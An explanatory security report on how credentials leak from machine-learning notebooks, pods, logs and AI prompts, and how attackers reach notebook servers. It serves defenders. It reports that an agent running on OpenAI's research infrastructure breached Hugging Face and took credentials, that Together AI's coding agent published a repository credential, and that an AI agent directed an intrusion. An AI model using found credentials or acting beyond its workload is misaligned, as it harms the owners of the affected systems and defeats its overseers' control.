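# Credential exposure and weak isolation in machine-learning notebooks and Kubernetes pods

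## Notebook servers, training pods and the credentials they use

Machine-learning research runs largely on shared computers. A researcher tries out code in a notebook, a document that mixes code, text and results, and then sends the working version to a cluster, a group of machines with the processors needed to train a model. Both steps require credentials, which are anything that proves identity to a system, such as a password, an API key, a token or a private key. The wider term "secret" covers credentials and any other value that must stay confidential. Anyone who can read a researcher's credentials can usually do what the researcher can do, and notebooks and training jobs run a lot of code written by other people that can read them.

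### From the browser to the cluster

A researcher who wants to fine-tune a language model on her laboratory's data might open a notebook in her browser. The browser displays the page, while a notebook server, a web service such as Jupyter or Marimo, runs her code on its host machine. The server passes each cell of code to a notebook kernel, the process that executes it. (This is different from the operating-system kernel, which controls the machine.) According to the conceptual guide from JupyterHub, a project that provides notebook servers for many users, a notebook kernel is an ordinary process that by default has the same data, permissions and user identity as the server that started it. A cell can therefore read any file the server can read, including keys left over from an earlier project.

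Jupyter requires a token by default because anyone with access to the server can run code on it. The server generates the token at start-up, prints it in the terminal and accepts it in a request header, in a login form or as part of a web address. Anyone who obtains an address containing the token can log in. Finer access controls are off by default, so every user who logs in can do everything. Jupyter's developers advise administrators to treat permission to run code as roughly equal to all other permissions combined.

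Her laboratory has dozens of researchers, so it uses JupyterHub. When she logs in, a component called the spawner starts her notebook server, and a proxy relays her browser's traffic to it. The choice of spawner determines how well her server is isolated from her colleagues' servers. The simplest spawner runs the servers as ordinary processes on a single machine, under different user names. Others run each server in a container, a group of processes that has its own view of files and network but shares the host's operating-system kernel. JupyterHub's developers warn that a badly configured spawner can let any user open any other user's files. The spawner also gives each server its first credential, an API token for reporting back to the hub. It passes the token in an environment variable, a named value that a process receives when it starts.

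Once the code works on a small sample, she submits a training job to a cluster run by Kubernetes, a widely used system for distributing containers over many machines. Each machine, physical or virtual, is called a node. The smallest unit Kubernetes runs is a pod, which is one or more containers that run together on one node. Her job includes a template that lists the software image, the hardware and the environment variables. Kubernetes creates the pod from this template and picks a node for it, usually one that is also running other people's pods. Kubernetes' *Pods* describes pods as "relatively ephemeral, disposable entities". Hers will exist until the training finishes, someone deletes it or the node fails.

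The laboratory gives each project a namespace, a named division of the cluster with its own permissions and quotas. Red Hat, which sells a platform of this kind, describes the same arrangement for researchers on NAIRR, the US national programme that provides computing for AI research.

People and programs create, inspect and delete all these objects through the Kubernetes API. A pod also has an identity there, called a service account, which it proves with a service account token. If the researcher names no account, Kubernetes assigns the namespace's default one and places its token in a file inside the pod, as Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods* explains. How much a thief can do with that token depends on whether the cluster uses role-based access control, which ties permissions to roles. If it does, the default account can do little beyond discovering which API functions exist,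 according to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*. If it doesn't, every pod has the equivalent of root access to the cluster and its nodes, according to JupyterHub's *Security*, a guide to running notebooks on Kubernetes.

JupyterHub withholds this token from notebook pods by default because, according to the same guide, users with access to the API might grant themselves more privileges or open other users' work. As a result, the researcher can submit her training job from the notebook only if an administrator assigns the notebook a service account with more permissions, or if she stores her own key there. In both cases, every cell she runs can access the credential.

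The metadata service, which users may never notice, is an address inside a cloud machine that gives temporary cloud credentials to software running there. Pods on the machine can reach it by default, and the credentials it supplies may be those of the node, as Rancher's *Kubernetes Security Best Practices* warns. A training pod can therefore get permissions that nobody meant to give it. JupyterHub blocks the address for the notebook pods it starts, but a training pod that a user submits separately needs its own block.

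### What the job must reach

A training job that could reach nothing would be fairly safe and quite useless. Hers needs most of the following.

| What the job reaches | What for | Usual credential |
|---|---|---|
| Container registry | The software image the pod starts from | Registry password or token |
| Source repository | The training code | Personal access token or private key |
| Package mirror | Python packages | None if public; password or token if private |
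| Training data store | The laboratory's own data | Database password or cloud credential |
| Model hub | The pretrained model she starts from | Access token, for private or restricted models |
| Experiment tracker | A record of settings and results | API key or password |
| Cloud storage | Checkpoints, saved copies of the model in training | Access key or temporary cloud credential |
| Model registry | The finished model, ready for others to use | API key, password or cloud credential |

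The registry password is normally stored in a Kubernetes Secret, the cluster object for sensitive data, and the node uses the password to fetch the image before any of her code runs. The training code uses most of the other credentials, so they have to be available inside the pod in some form.

Most of these credentials are bearer credentials, which work for whoever holds them. D2iQ's *Service Account Tokens in Kubernetes v1.24* describes how a service account token is sent in the header of each request. A copied token gives the same access as the original until it expires or someone revokes it. Passwords and API keys also work for anyone who copies them. Private keys and some cloud keys sign a request instead of being sent with it, but a thief who copies the key can sign requests too. A second factor, the usual remedy for stolen passwords, is little help here because a training job may log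 in when nobody is present to approve it.

Attackers can often use a credential for one system to gain access to others, which security specialists call lateral movement. *Becoming the trainer* describes attacks that Hawkins and colleagues at IBM X-Force Red have carried out for clients (IBM sells security testing and incident response). In one, the attacker takes a data scientist's cloud login from a workstation, opens the scientist's notebook and finds the password to MLflow, an experiment tracker, in clear text. MLflow also contains a model registry, so the same password is enough to download the models. In another, the attacker uses a stolen token for the source repository to alter the training code. When the training environment fetches and runs that code, the attacker gains access to the machine, where environment variables "frequently" hold credentials for trackers and data stores.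 These exercises show that the attacks work, but not how many organisations are vulnerable to them.

Defenders try to leave fewer credentials exposed and to limit what an attacker can do with a stolen one. A secret manager stores secrets encrypted, releases them to authorised callers and logs each release. Short-lived credentials expire automatically, usually within minutes or hours. Under workload identity, a pod exchanges proof of its identity for short-lived cloud credentials, so no one has to store a key. Least privilege means giving each person or program only the permissions its task needs. To detect misuse that still happens, defenders use runtime monitoring, which watches processes, file reads, network connections and API calls while software runs.

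### Three observations from practitioners

According to OffSecML, a wiki on attacking machine-learning systems, notebooks often contain plain-text credentials, and users usually share a host where they can read or change one another's notebooks without the owner's knowledge. The wiki also says that notebooks are usually short-lived and lack the security controls needed to see what happened in them, and that organisations treat them as places for experiments while connecting them to production data and model stores.

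These are generalisations from people who break into such systems professionally, and the wiki gives no counts. Later sections compare them with measurements. *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* (2024), which draws on work at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, provides some outside support. It notes that Jupyter's logs mostly track usability and performance, and are little use for spotting abusive behaviour. Jupyter's traffic is also encrypted, which makes it hard for network monitors to detect that behaviour instead.

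A pod's short life also has a security benefit. Current versions of Kubernetes revoke the pod's automatically mounted API token 60 seconds after the pod's scheduled deletion time, whereas versions before 1.22 created long-term tokens. Kubernetes does not revoke the tracker password that the researcher typed into her template, so the password still works after the pod is deleted, even though the evidence of who read it may be gone.

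### Why research environments differ from production

A production service typically runs one program that a team has reviewed, so an unexpected command on the machine is a reason for alarm. Notebook users, however, routinely run new and unpredictable commands as part of their work. Jupyter's developers write that "the whole point of Jupyter is arbitrary code execution", and they don't want to limit what a notebook can do. A rule against launching a shell or reading a large number of files would stop an intruder, but it would also block a researcher's ordinary work.

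The software also changes from run to run. *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (Jiang, Pressato and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a notebook from Google DeepMind whose first cell installs packages by name, without specifying versions. Whoever runs that cell gets whatever the package index supplies that day, and the code runs with that person's permissions. Production teams can fix the versions and build the image in advance, but a researcher trying out three libraries in an afternoon has little reason to do so.

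Notebook software started out as a tool for one person on one machine. Jiang and colleagues examined security-related changes to Jupyter's server software and found that most of them repaired vulnerabilities, but some relaxed protections to make single-user installation easier. One suppressed warnings about missing encryption, which is reasonable on a laptop but not on a shared server running the same code. *The SDSC Satellite Reverse Proxy Service for Launching Secure Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) describes how the San Diego Supercomputer Center at first relied on a campaign to teach users the risks and encourage them to encrypt their own connections, while it looked for a safer way to offer notebooks.

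Much of this stems from a preference for speed, which even well-funded laboratories share. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a Kubernetes research cluster that already denied outbound connections unless they were on an approved list, and that used stronger container isolation for some higher-risk tasks. The company still considered it vital in some cases to allow exceptions, with compensating controls, because research needs change so fast. Two years later it set a stricter standard for running untrusted code and cutting workloads off from the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that this work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that a significant number of workloads were still on hold at publication that August. A laboratory with less money would presumably find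 such costs and delays harder to absorb.

### Five threats

The credentials in the researcher's notebook and pod face five kinds of threat, which differ mainly in where the attacker starts. That starting point largely determines which defence can help.

An attacker on the internet starts with no access and may get in through an unprotected notebook server, a flaw in the server's software, or a credential that someone published or gave away in a phishing attack. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2022 ransomware attack in which misconfigured security settings allowed attackers to encrypt users' notebooks.

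When a researcher uses a malicious package or dataset, its code runs inside her own process, so it bypasses the login page and can read whatever she can read. Some model file formats can also run code when a program loads them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a dataset ran code on one of the company's processing machines. The intruder then used that access to take cloud and cluster credentials.

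An attacker may be another user of the cluster or an outsider who has taken over a user's account. Both already have access to a pod, possibly on the same node as the target, and try to break into someone else's. The container and the service account's permissions are supposed to prevent this, but either can fail. eSecurity Planet's *Red Hat OpenShift AI Flaw Enables Full Cluster Takeover* describes a case of excessive permissions. The recommended remedies included letting only trusted groups create jobs, which is awkward because people use the platform to run jobs.

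An insider is an employee or contractor who misuses access that the organisation granted, for instance by copying model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Container isolation doesn't prevent this because the insider already has access. OpenAI's 2024 design required temporary approval from several people for access to storage holding weights.

The newest threat is an AI agent running in the environment. An agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions, such as running commands or calling services, and then carries them out. Researchers use agents to write and run experiments, and they train and test agents on the same clusters. An agent can use any credential it finds, at any hour and much faster than a person, even if no human intends harm. Hugging Face attributed the intrusion into its systems to an autonomous agent of unknown origin. Five days later, OpenAI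 announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The agent reached Hugging Face from the internet through a malicious dataset while running as a workload on OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

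## How credentials end up in notebook files, outputs and logs

Researchers seldom mean to store a credential in a notebook. They paste one in to get past a login error. The software then saves copies that they may never look at, and deleting the original leaves most of them in place.

### What a notebook file contains

A Jupyter notebook is a text file in JSON, a common format for structured data. It contains a list of cells and metadata about the whole notebook, such as its programming language. For each code cell, the file stores the code, the outputs from its last run, a number showing the order in which it ran, and metadata about the cell. Outputs can be printed text, tables, error messages or images. Text cells hold the author's notes.

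Anyone who shares a notebook file shares its saved results along with the code. Wiz, which sells a secret scanner, reports in *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI* that people are unsure whether to treat notebooks as code, text or logs. The ignore list in Git, the usual system for recording versions of code, can exclude a whole notebook but can't exclude only its outputs.

Wiz found several ways for a key to end up in a notebook's output. A researcher may print it on purpose while debugging. She may also end a cell with the name of the variable that holds the key, which makes the notebook display its value, or call a diagnostic function that lists a program's settings, including the API key. One developer followed good practice by loading a key from the environment, but then printed the configuration that contained it.

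### Following one key

Suppose the researcher's key for her experiment tracker is the invented string "demo-key-4817". She assigns it to a variable in the notebook's third cell. The login fails, so she prints the tracker's settings in the seventh cell, and the key appears in the output. When she saves, Jupyter writes the notebook file and a checkpoint, which is a backup copy in a hidden folder beside it. She commits the notebook to Git and uploads it to the laboratory's repository, and a colleague downloads a copy. The next day she notices the key, deletes the third cell and lets Jupyter save the change automatically.

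| Copy of the key | After she deletes the third cell | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Code of the third cell | Gone from the current file | Nothing more needed |
| Output of the seventh cell | Still there | Clearing the output |
| Kernel memory | Still there | Restarting the kernel |
| Checkpoint | Still there, in code and output | Clearing the output, then saving by hand |
| Kernel's history of executed code | Still there | Deleting the entry from the history database |
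| Earlier Git commit | Still there | Rewriting the repository's history |
| Colleague's copy | Still there | The colleague deleting it |

The checkpoint remains unchanged because Jupyter's automatic saves update only the notebook file. IPython, the program behind most Python notebook kernels, normally records executed code in a history database in the user's home directory. If she reruns the seventh cell without restarting the kernel, it may well print the key again.

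*I scanned 5000 random Jupyter Notebooks from GitHub*, by the maker of a notebook scanner, warns that an output often remains after a developer deletes the code cell. Deleting a whole cell removes its own output from the current file, but the key remains in an output if a different cell printed it, or if the developer erases the line of code and leaves the cell.

Revoking the key at the tracker makes every copy useless, but owners often fail to do this. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* reports that 88% of 10,616 publicly leaked keys for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, still worked when tested in August 2026. The median working key was five years old. Truffle Security sells a scanner and published the figures to launch a product. The test covered only keys that had worked when the company first found them, so it left out keys that their owners had revoked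 quickly.

### Environment variables, configuration files and logs

Moving the key out of the notebook helps only if its new location is harder to read. Code in a notebook can read the kernel's environment variables, and programs that the kernel starts normally inherit them. If the researcher sets the variable by typing a command in a terminal, the shell usually saves the command, including the key, in a history file.

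Many developers instead put their variables in an environment file, a short text file that a program loads when it starts. Attackers search for these files. ai.rud.is (2026), a site that reports on honeypots (decoy servers), describes a thief who tried a decoy AWS credential ten seconds after the decoy service issued it.

AI coding tools have added another kind of configuration file that can hold credentials, called mcp.json. Many of these tools connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol, and Wiz found that the setup instructions for many of those connections, including GitHub's official one, told users to write the key directly into this file.

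These files often sit in the researcher's home directory. Clusters commonly mount that directory in every notebook and job she starts, so a key she saved for one project is readable from all the others. If the file permissions are loose, her colleagues can read it too.

Server logs are harder for notebook users to control because they may not know what the logs record. In Jupyter Notebook versions before 6.4.10, any internal server error made the server log the request's headers, including the browser's authentication cookie. Anyone who could read the log, which did not require root access, could use the cookie to access the server. Jupyter's developers disclosed this flaw, CVE-2022-24758, in March 2022 and released a patch. Upgrading stops the server from logging cookies this way but does not erase them from old logs.

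Surana, a researcher at the security software company Trend Micro, found similar leaks in Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's hosted service for building models. The service attaches shared storage to each researcher's virtual machine, using the storage account's main access key as a password. The command that attached the storage included the key, and the machine recorded the command in two logs, one for start-up errors and one for system authorisation. After Microsoft fixed both leaks, Surana examined the fix and found the key in clear text in the configuration files of two background programs.

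He then found a user's token in a third log. When a user closed a Jupyter terminal, the request included the token in the web address, and a proxy on the machine logged the address. Tokens lasted about 90 minutes on average, long enough for another user to copy one and impersonate its owner.

These leaks were more serious because of the service's design: every machine in a workspace had the same file share, and any user could open or change another user's notebooks. Surana concluded that if an attacker compromised one user or machine, the owner should treat the whole workspace as compromised. Microsoft fixed the leaks under CVE-2023-23382, and Surana confirmed that the access key and the token no longer appeared in files on the machine. He reports no change to the shared storage. He also found a public support request in which a user was asked to post logs from the folder where the start-up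 log had contained the key.

### How often public notebooks contain credentials

Three scans of public code help test OffSecML's claim that notebooks often contain plain-text credentials. Two are Wiz's study and the scan of 5,000 notebooks. In the third, NVIDIA's AI Red Team, a group of security testers, searched code from Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions.

| Scan | Sample | Detection method | Found | Tested for validity? |
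|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | About 3.5 million Python files and notebooks run on Kaggle from April 2020 to August 2023 | TruffleHog, Truffle Security's open-source scanner | Over 140 unique credentials | Yes, and only working ones counted |
| *I scanned 5000 random Jupyter Notebooks from GitHub* | 5,000 notebooks from GitHub and Kaggle | The author's own scanner | 26 strings in known key formats, 1,069 other possible secrets | Author reports testing only the two AWS keys, both inactive |
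| Wiz | Thousands of public repositories | Wiz's own method, only partly disclosed | Hundreds of credentials, with notebooks the most leak-prone file type | Yes |

None of the three gives the share of notebooks that contain a working credential. In the scan of 5,000 notebooks, at most 26 (about 0.5%) contained a string in a known key format. The scan's headline figure of 1,273 "detected threats" includes 178 suspected prompt injections, which are instructions meant to mislead a language model and are unrelated to stored keys.

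NVIDIA found about one credential for every 25,000 files, whereas the smaller scan found about one for every 190 notebooks. Much of this 130-fold gap probably comes from how the two scans counted credentials. NVIDIA excluded duplicates and credentials that no longer worked, and its sample contained many saved versions of the same files. NVIDIA also missed any type of credential that TruffleHog could not recognise or test. The smaller scan counted any string that looked like a credential.

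Wiz's finding that notebooks leak more than other files is the most relevant, but also the hardest to check, because the company does not fully explain how it chose its repositories and does not give the number of files of each type. Wiz says it did not target AI projects, yet half of the ten most common types of secret were related to AI. The most common secrets in notebooks were keys for Hugging Face, Azure OpenAI and the experiment tracker Weights & Biases.

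Jiang and colleagues reported no security issues in notebook documents themselves, but researchers looking for software flaws can easily miss a key that a user pasted in.

Counts for code in general are larger. GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), from another company that sells secret scanning, reports 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, up 34% from the year before. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cautions that a vendor's count depends on what the detector covers, how the vendor defines a secret and whether it removes duplicates, so it is not a census. Also, a detected secret may never have worked.

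Private notebooks could contain more credentials than public ones. Some people remove their keys before publishing a notebook. GitHub also scans public code and alerts some providers to exposed keys, which they may then revoke, but files on a laboratory's own storage may not be scanned. Kaggle competitions usually supply the data, so entrants have less need for database passwords than people working in a laboratory.

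Other differences could make leaks more common in public notebooks than in a laboratory's own files. NVIDIA suggests that Kaggle users may be careless because the site keeps their code away from their real infrastructure, and that code on GitHub might look more secure because more of it is meant for production. Even so, its scan of more than 300 highly ranked machine-learning repositories on GitHub also found credentials. The public scans show that researchers leak working keys, but a laboratory has to scan its own files to learn its own rate.

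Checking only the laboratory's official repositories would not be enough, because 56% of the secrets that Wiz judged could affect a company were in employees' personal repositories.

### Copies made by AI assistants

When the researcher asks an AI assistant why her login fails, the assistant collects text from the notebook, such as nearby cells, outputs and error messages, and sends it as a prompt to the company that runs the model. If that text includes the output of the seventh cell, the company receives the tracker key. It may keep the prompt in a log, and the assistant may save the conversation on her machine. An agent that can open files may also read an environment file without her pasting anything.

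Users also send credentials deliberately. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) covers 230,935 sessions with AI agents and describes users who paste an entire environment file with a short request to continue from a failed run. Strings in the format of OpenAI project keys appeared under 112 user names. That count comes from pattern matching after filtering out obvious placeholders, and the sessions were not specific to notebooks.

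Dragos, a company that sells security monitoring for industrial systems, tested what happens to credentials after they reach AI providers. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that Dragos seeded two million prompts with canary tokens, decoys that raise an alert when someone uses them. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Dragos sent the prompts to widely used AI services from July to November 2026. Each prompt contained unique web links and credentials, including AWS keys for empty accounts, so any use of a key identified the prompt it came from.

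Attackers were stealing data from three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, they took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. They tried some of the keys within hours, searched for more credentials and tried to create their own users.

Some of the stolen requests were sent with a setting used to ask the provider not to retain them, according to the Chinese-language article *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026). The article also describes resellers who could read customers' prompts in their own request logs without breaking into anything. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, dropped three of them and withdrew the no-retention label from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution, according to its announcement *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers*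 (2026). It said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

The experiment shows that a key in a prompt can reach people who will try to use it, even if the customer has asked the provider to keep nothing. It did not measure notebooks, and Dragos itself put a credential in every prompt, so the results don't show how often a notebook assistant sends a real one. The fact that three providers were breached also doesn't establish how likely any particular prompt is to leak.

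An incident at Together AI, which runs models for customers, combined several of these leaks. According to Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, the company kept samples of customers' prompts in a private repository for testing. Its AI coding agent then committed a credential for that repository to public code. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* reports that an outsider used the credential to download the samples, which included five decoys that security researchers had planted, and then tested secrets found in the samples.

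A language model can retain a key from a notebook in its training data, even after the notebook is deleted from GitHub. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) describes recovering keys for Google and DeepSeek services from three models by prompting them with code. Each key had a public match on GitHub, which suggests that the models had memorised real leaks. The study did not test whether the keys still worked.

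### Input prompts, output stripping and secret scanners

The most direct remedy is to keep the key out of the file. Python's password prompt asks for a value when a cell runs and hides what the user types, so the key appears in neither the code nor the output. An ordinary text prompt is riskier because the notebook may save the typed answer as output. With either prompt, the key stays in the kernel's memory, where a later cell could print it. A training job that starts at night has nobody to answer a prompt, so NVIDIA also lists environment variables, secret managers and short-lived tokens as alternatives.

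Output stripping deletes a notebook's outputs before Git records the file. It removes an unusual database password as reliably as a well-known company's token because it doesn't have to recognise either. In the example, it would have kept the seventh cell's output out of the repository, but the key in the third cell would still have gone in. Stripping also removes plots and tables that colleagues may want to see, so researchers have a reason to turn it off.

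A secret scanner searches files for strings that look like credentials. Many scanners can run as a pre-commit hook, a program that Git runs before it records a change and that can reject the change. The hook would have stopped the key in the third cell from being committed if the scanner recognised the key and the researcher had installed the hook and didn't bypass it. Scanning after the upload can still find the key, but someone then has to revoke it.

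Researchers judge secret scanners by precision, the share of alerts that are real secrets, and recall, the share of real secrets that trigger an alert. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) tested nine tools. GitHub's scanner had the best precision, 75%, but its recall was 6%. Given 100 secrets, a tool with those scores would raise about eight alerts, six of them correct, and miss the other 94 secrets. Five of the nine tools had a precision below 7%, which means they raised at least 13 false alarms for every real secret they found, probably enough to make a researcher stop reading the alerts.

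Using more context can improve both precision and recall. *AssetHarvester* (2024) presents a tool that looks for a database password together with the database it opens. The tool reached 92% precision and 90% recall, while nine existing tools stayed below 50% precision and 41% recall. Its developers derived the search patterns from a sample of their own benchmark, so it may perform worse on unfamiliar code.

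Newer tests also show that scanners miss credentials. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) collected 194 credentials from the code of 113 business web applications, and all nine scanners tested missed 27 of them. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) varied the text surrounding the same kinds of keys. Her own scanner found at least 99.8% of them in ten contexts, but only 52% when the key ended in a hyphen. Gitleaks, a widely used open-source scanner, recognised many types of key only when the key was followed by a character from a fixed list. TruffleHog did not have this weakness but covered the fewest types. Across the ten types she compared, the differences in recall were not statistically significant.

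Mishra's result matters for notebooks because they are saved as JSON, which changes the characters around a key. If the researcher puts her key in double quotes, the saved file has a backslash before each quotation mark, so a backslash directly follows the key. A scanner that reads the raw file might miss a key that it would find in an ordinary Python file. Converting the notebook to Python first, as NVIDIA did for a separate code-analysis tool, avoids this problem but discards the outputs.

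Scanners also miss keys for some services that researchers use. Wiz reports that at least one popular scanner misses Weights & Biases keys, the third most common type of secret Wiz found in notebooks. Before relying on a scanner, a laboratory can test whether it finds invented keys, in the formats its researchers use, saved in the code, outputs and text cells of a notebook. The laboratory would need to turn off any setting that hides keys that don't work, because that setting would also hide the invented ones.

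## How outsiders gain access to a notebook server

An attacker who gains access to a researcher's notebook server can read the keys in her files even if she hasn't published them, because the server runs any code sent by someone it accepts as a user.

### Why access amounts to a shell

A shell is a program that runs typed commands on a machine. Jupyter and Marimo both offer one through a terminal in the browser. Help Net Security's *Jupyter Notebook unwittingly opens huge server security hole* compares Jupyter's terminal to an ordinary login on the host. Turning the terminal off makes little difference, since code in a notebook cell can start the same programs.

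The intruder gets the permissions of the account that runs the server. On a workstation, that is usually the researcher's own account. In a container, it is often root, the administrator account. Raj, Kennedy and Staicu (2026), who work for the software-security vendor Endor Labs, report in *Root in One Request* that Marimo's default container images run the server as root.

NVIDIA's *Evaluating the Security of Jupyter Environments* describes how an attacker with enough access can attach a second client to a kernel that a researcher is already using. The attacker can then redefine her functions or replace an imported library with a malicious copy, which could damage the model she is training.

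### Four checks before code runs

An outsider must first be able to reach the server. By default, Jupyter accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. A researcher can change one setting to open her notebook from another computer, but this may expose the server to more people than she intended.

In April 2020, cryptocurrency-mining containers appeared on tens of Kubernetes clusters, most of which ran Kubeflow, a toolkit for machine learning on Kubernetes. *Misconfigured Kubeflow workloads are a security risk*, a report by Microsoft, traces the attack to Kubeflow's web dashboard. Microsoft, which sells monitoring for such clusters, inferred this from the software on the affected clusters and from a default namespace name that appeared on many of them. Kubeflow kept the dashboard off the internet by default, so users had to open a tunnel to it, and Microsoft believes some exposed it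 to avoid this step. Anyone who found an exposed dashboard could start a notebook server from a container image of their choice. They could also run code in a notebook and use its service account, which by default had permission to start more containers in its namespace.

An outsider who can reach the server may still need a login token or password. If neither is required, anyone who finds the server can run shell commands on it. Cado Security, a cloud-security company, recorded such an attack on a Jupyter honeypot in September 2023. According to Dark Reading's *Jupyter Notebook Ripe for Cloud Credential Theft, Researchers Warn* (2023), the attacker installed a cryptocurrency miner and software to hide it, took decoy AWS tokens and tried to log in with them. Cado Security's *Qubitstrike* concludes from the pace of the commands, which took 195 seconds in all, that a person typed them. The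 attacker had probably found the server through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. The time spent finding it isn't included in the 195 seconds that press coverage gave for the compromise.

Matt Muir, a researcher at Cado, told Dark Reading that most exposed servers are mistakes, though a lecturer might open one on purpose so that students can connect from anywhere. Attackers were still looking for exposed servers eighteen months later, when *Exposed Jupyter Notebooks Targeted to Deliver Cryptominer* (Gould, 2025) described a new campaign that had reached the Cado team's honeypot.

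Outsiders can also get past a login if they learn the token. The San Diego Supercomputer Center found that its users were starting notebooks over unencrypted connections, where an eavesdropper could read the address and the password. It also found that users didn't realise the address needed protecting.

The third check is whether a request comes from the notebook server's own pages. A browser that has logged in to the server may attach its login cookie to requests that a different site triggers. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page uses this behaviour to send commands in the researcher's name. The server can refuse these commands by checking the request's origin (the site it came from) or by requiring a secret value that only its own pages can read. Jupyter turns on protection against forged requests by default, but a configuration file can turn it off. A server without it is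 at risk even on a laptop that nobody can reach from outside, because the attacker's request comes from the researcher's own browser.

Last, the server has to confirm the user's identity each time a connection that can run code opens. Notebooks send code and results over WebSockets, connections that begin as a normal web request and then stay open in both directions. Marimo's developers protected the notebook's connection but forgot the terminal's, so an outsider could open a terminal without logging in, even though the login page looked normal.

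### The Marimo flaw

Marimo's server had a shared component that marked each incoming connection as logged in or not. It didn't refuse WebSocket connections that weren't logged in, so the code handling each type of connection had to do that itself. The code for notebook sessions did, but the code for the terminal checked only that the server allowed editing and that the operating system supported terminals. If both were true, an outsider could open a shell with a single connection and no password.

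Marimo's developers published an advisory about the flaw, CVE-2026-39987, at 21:50 UTC on 8 April 2026. Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) records the first attack on a Sysdig honeypot at 07:31 the next morning, 9 hours and 41 minutes later. Sysdig, which sells runtime monitoring, set up its honeypots only after the advisory appeared, so it could have missed earlier attacks elsewhere.

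The intruder first ran a short script to confirm that commands worked, then came back two minutes later and looked around by hand. In a third session, which took less than three minutes, they opened the environment file, copied the fake AWS keys in it and searched for SSH keys, which give access to other machines. Another 125 addresses scanned the honeypots in the first twelve hours, but none used the flaw.

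Sysdig says no public exploit code existed at the time, but Raj and colleagues say the advisory contained a full working demonstration. Either way, the attacker needed little more than the advisory. Sysdig suggests that such speed implies attackers use AI to turn advisories into exploits, although it describes this intruder's exploration as manual.

More attackers followed, and Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-39987 update*, counts 662 exploit events from 11 addresses (his timeline lists 12) between 11 and 14 April. The intruders most often listed the server's environment variables to find credentials. One tried more than fifteen ways to open an outgoing connection to his own machine. When all failed, he took a database password from the environment and logged in to a decoy database. Another used a stolen password to copy the contents of a decoy data store, including an administrator's session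 token. A third installed remote-control malware from a page on Hugging Face, which reputation filters treated as safe.

Sysdig recorded an intrusion on 10 May and concluded that an AI agent chose the commands after entry. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes how the attacker took two cloud credentials from the notebook's host and used them to get an SSH key from AWS Secrets Manager. The key gave access to a bastion, a machine that controls entry to an internal network. From there, the agent copied an internal database in under two minutes. Clark says the whole attack took under an hour, but his timeline covers about 69 minutes.

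The September report concerned a human attacker. Mascellino (2026), in *Human Attacker Hits Machine-Speed Exploitation of Marimo RCE*, relays Sysdig's finding that the attacker went from a vulnerable notebook to an SSH bastion in eight seconds, again using a key from AWS Secrets Manager. The eight seconds covers only the final run, which the attacker started with one command after spending about four hours writing and debugging eight scripts and storing them on the notebook's host. A defender would have had hours to respond if they had noticed the earlier sessions, but almost no time if they were waiting for the bastion login.

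Marimo 0.23.0 fixes the vulnerability. The advisory's text lists 0.20.4 as the last affected version, and Mascellino's article repeats this, but Raj and colleagues point out that the advisory's corrected version range includes every release before 0.23.0. An administrator who relied on the text could have left a vulnerable release running.

According to GCVE, a vulnerability database, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 23 April, two weeks after the first recorded attack. Federal agencies had until 7 May to fix it. A laboratory that waited for the listing or installed updates weekly would have acted too late. Marimo's small user base offered little protection, even though attackers usually scan for much more popular programs.

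### Malicious notebooks and editor plugins

An attacker can also get in through a malicious notebook that the researcher opens. Jupyter guards against this by treating a notebook from someone else as untrusted until she runs a cell in it. Until then, Jupyter removes scripts from the notebook's contents before displaying them.

Sonar, which sells code-analysis tools, found ways around these protections in two programs that open notebooks outside the ordinary browser. Nizry's *More than just data* describes three attacks, which need different amounts of help from the victim.

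The first flaw affects JupyterLab Desktop, an application that runs Jupyter in its own window. If a researcher connects to a server address from an attacker, a script hidden in the address runs inside the application. The script can change the settings used to start Jupyter and add commands the attacker chooses. The developers never fixed the flaw. Shortly after Sonar reported it in August 2025, they announced that the application would get no more security updates.

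The second, CVE-2025-59842, starts with a link inside a mathematical formula. Jupyter makes links in untrusted notebooks open in a separate window, but it did not do this for links in formulas. If the researcher clicks one in JupyterLab Desktop, the attacker's page replaces the notebook in the application's window, where it can request the address of her local server. That address contains the login token. Jupyter's server accepts requests from other sites if they carry the token, so the page can upload a notebook, mark it as trusted and run it. The developers fixed the handling of these links in JupyterLab itself.

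In the third, CVE-2026-25847, the researcher only has to visit a malicious website while a notebook is open in a JetBrains code editor. The editor runs a small web server on her machine and normally accepts sensitive requests only from trusted sites. But the notebook plugin would connect to any server named in a web address, including one that sent back a malicious script, and the editor then treated the script as its own. What the script could do depended on which other plugins she had installed. Sonar was able to run commands by adding a plugin that can open a terminal. JetBrains released a fix in January 2026, five months after the report.

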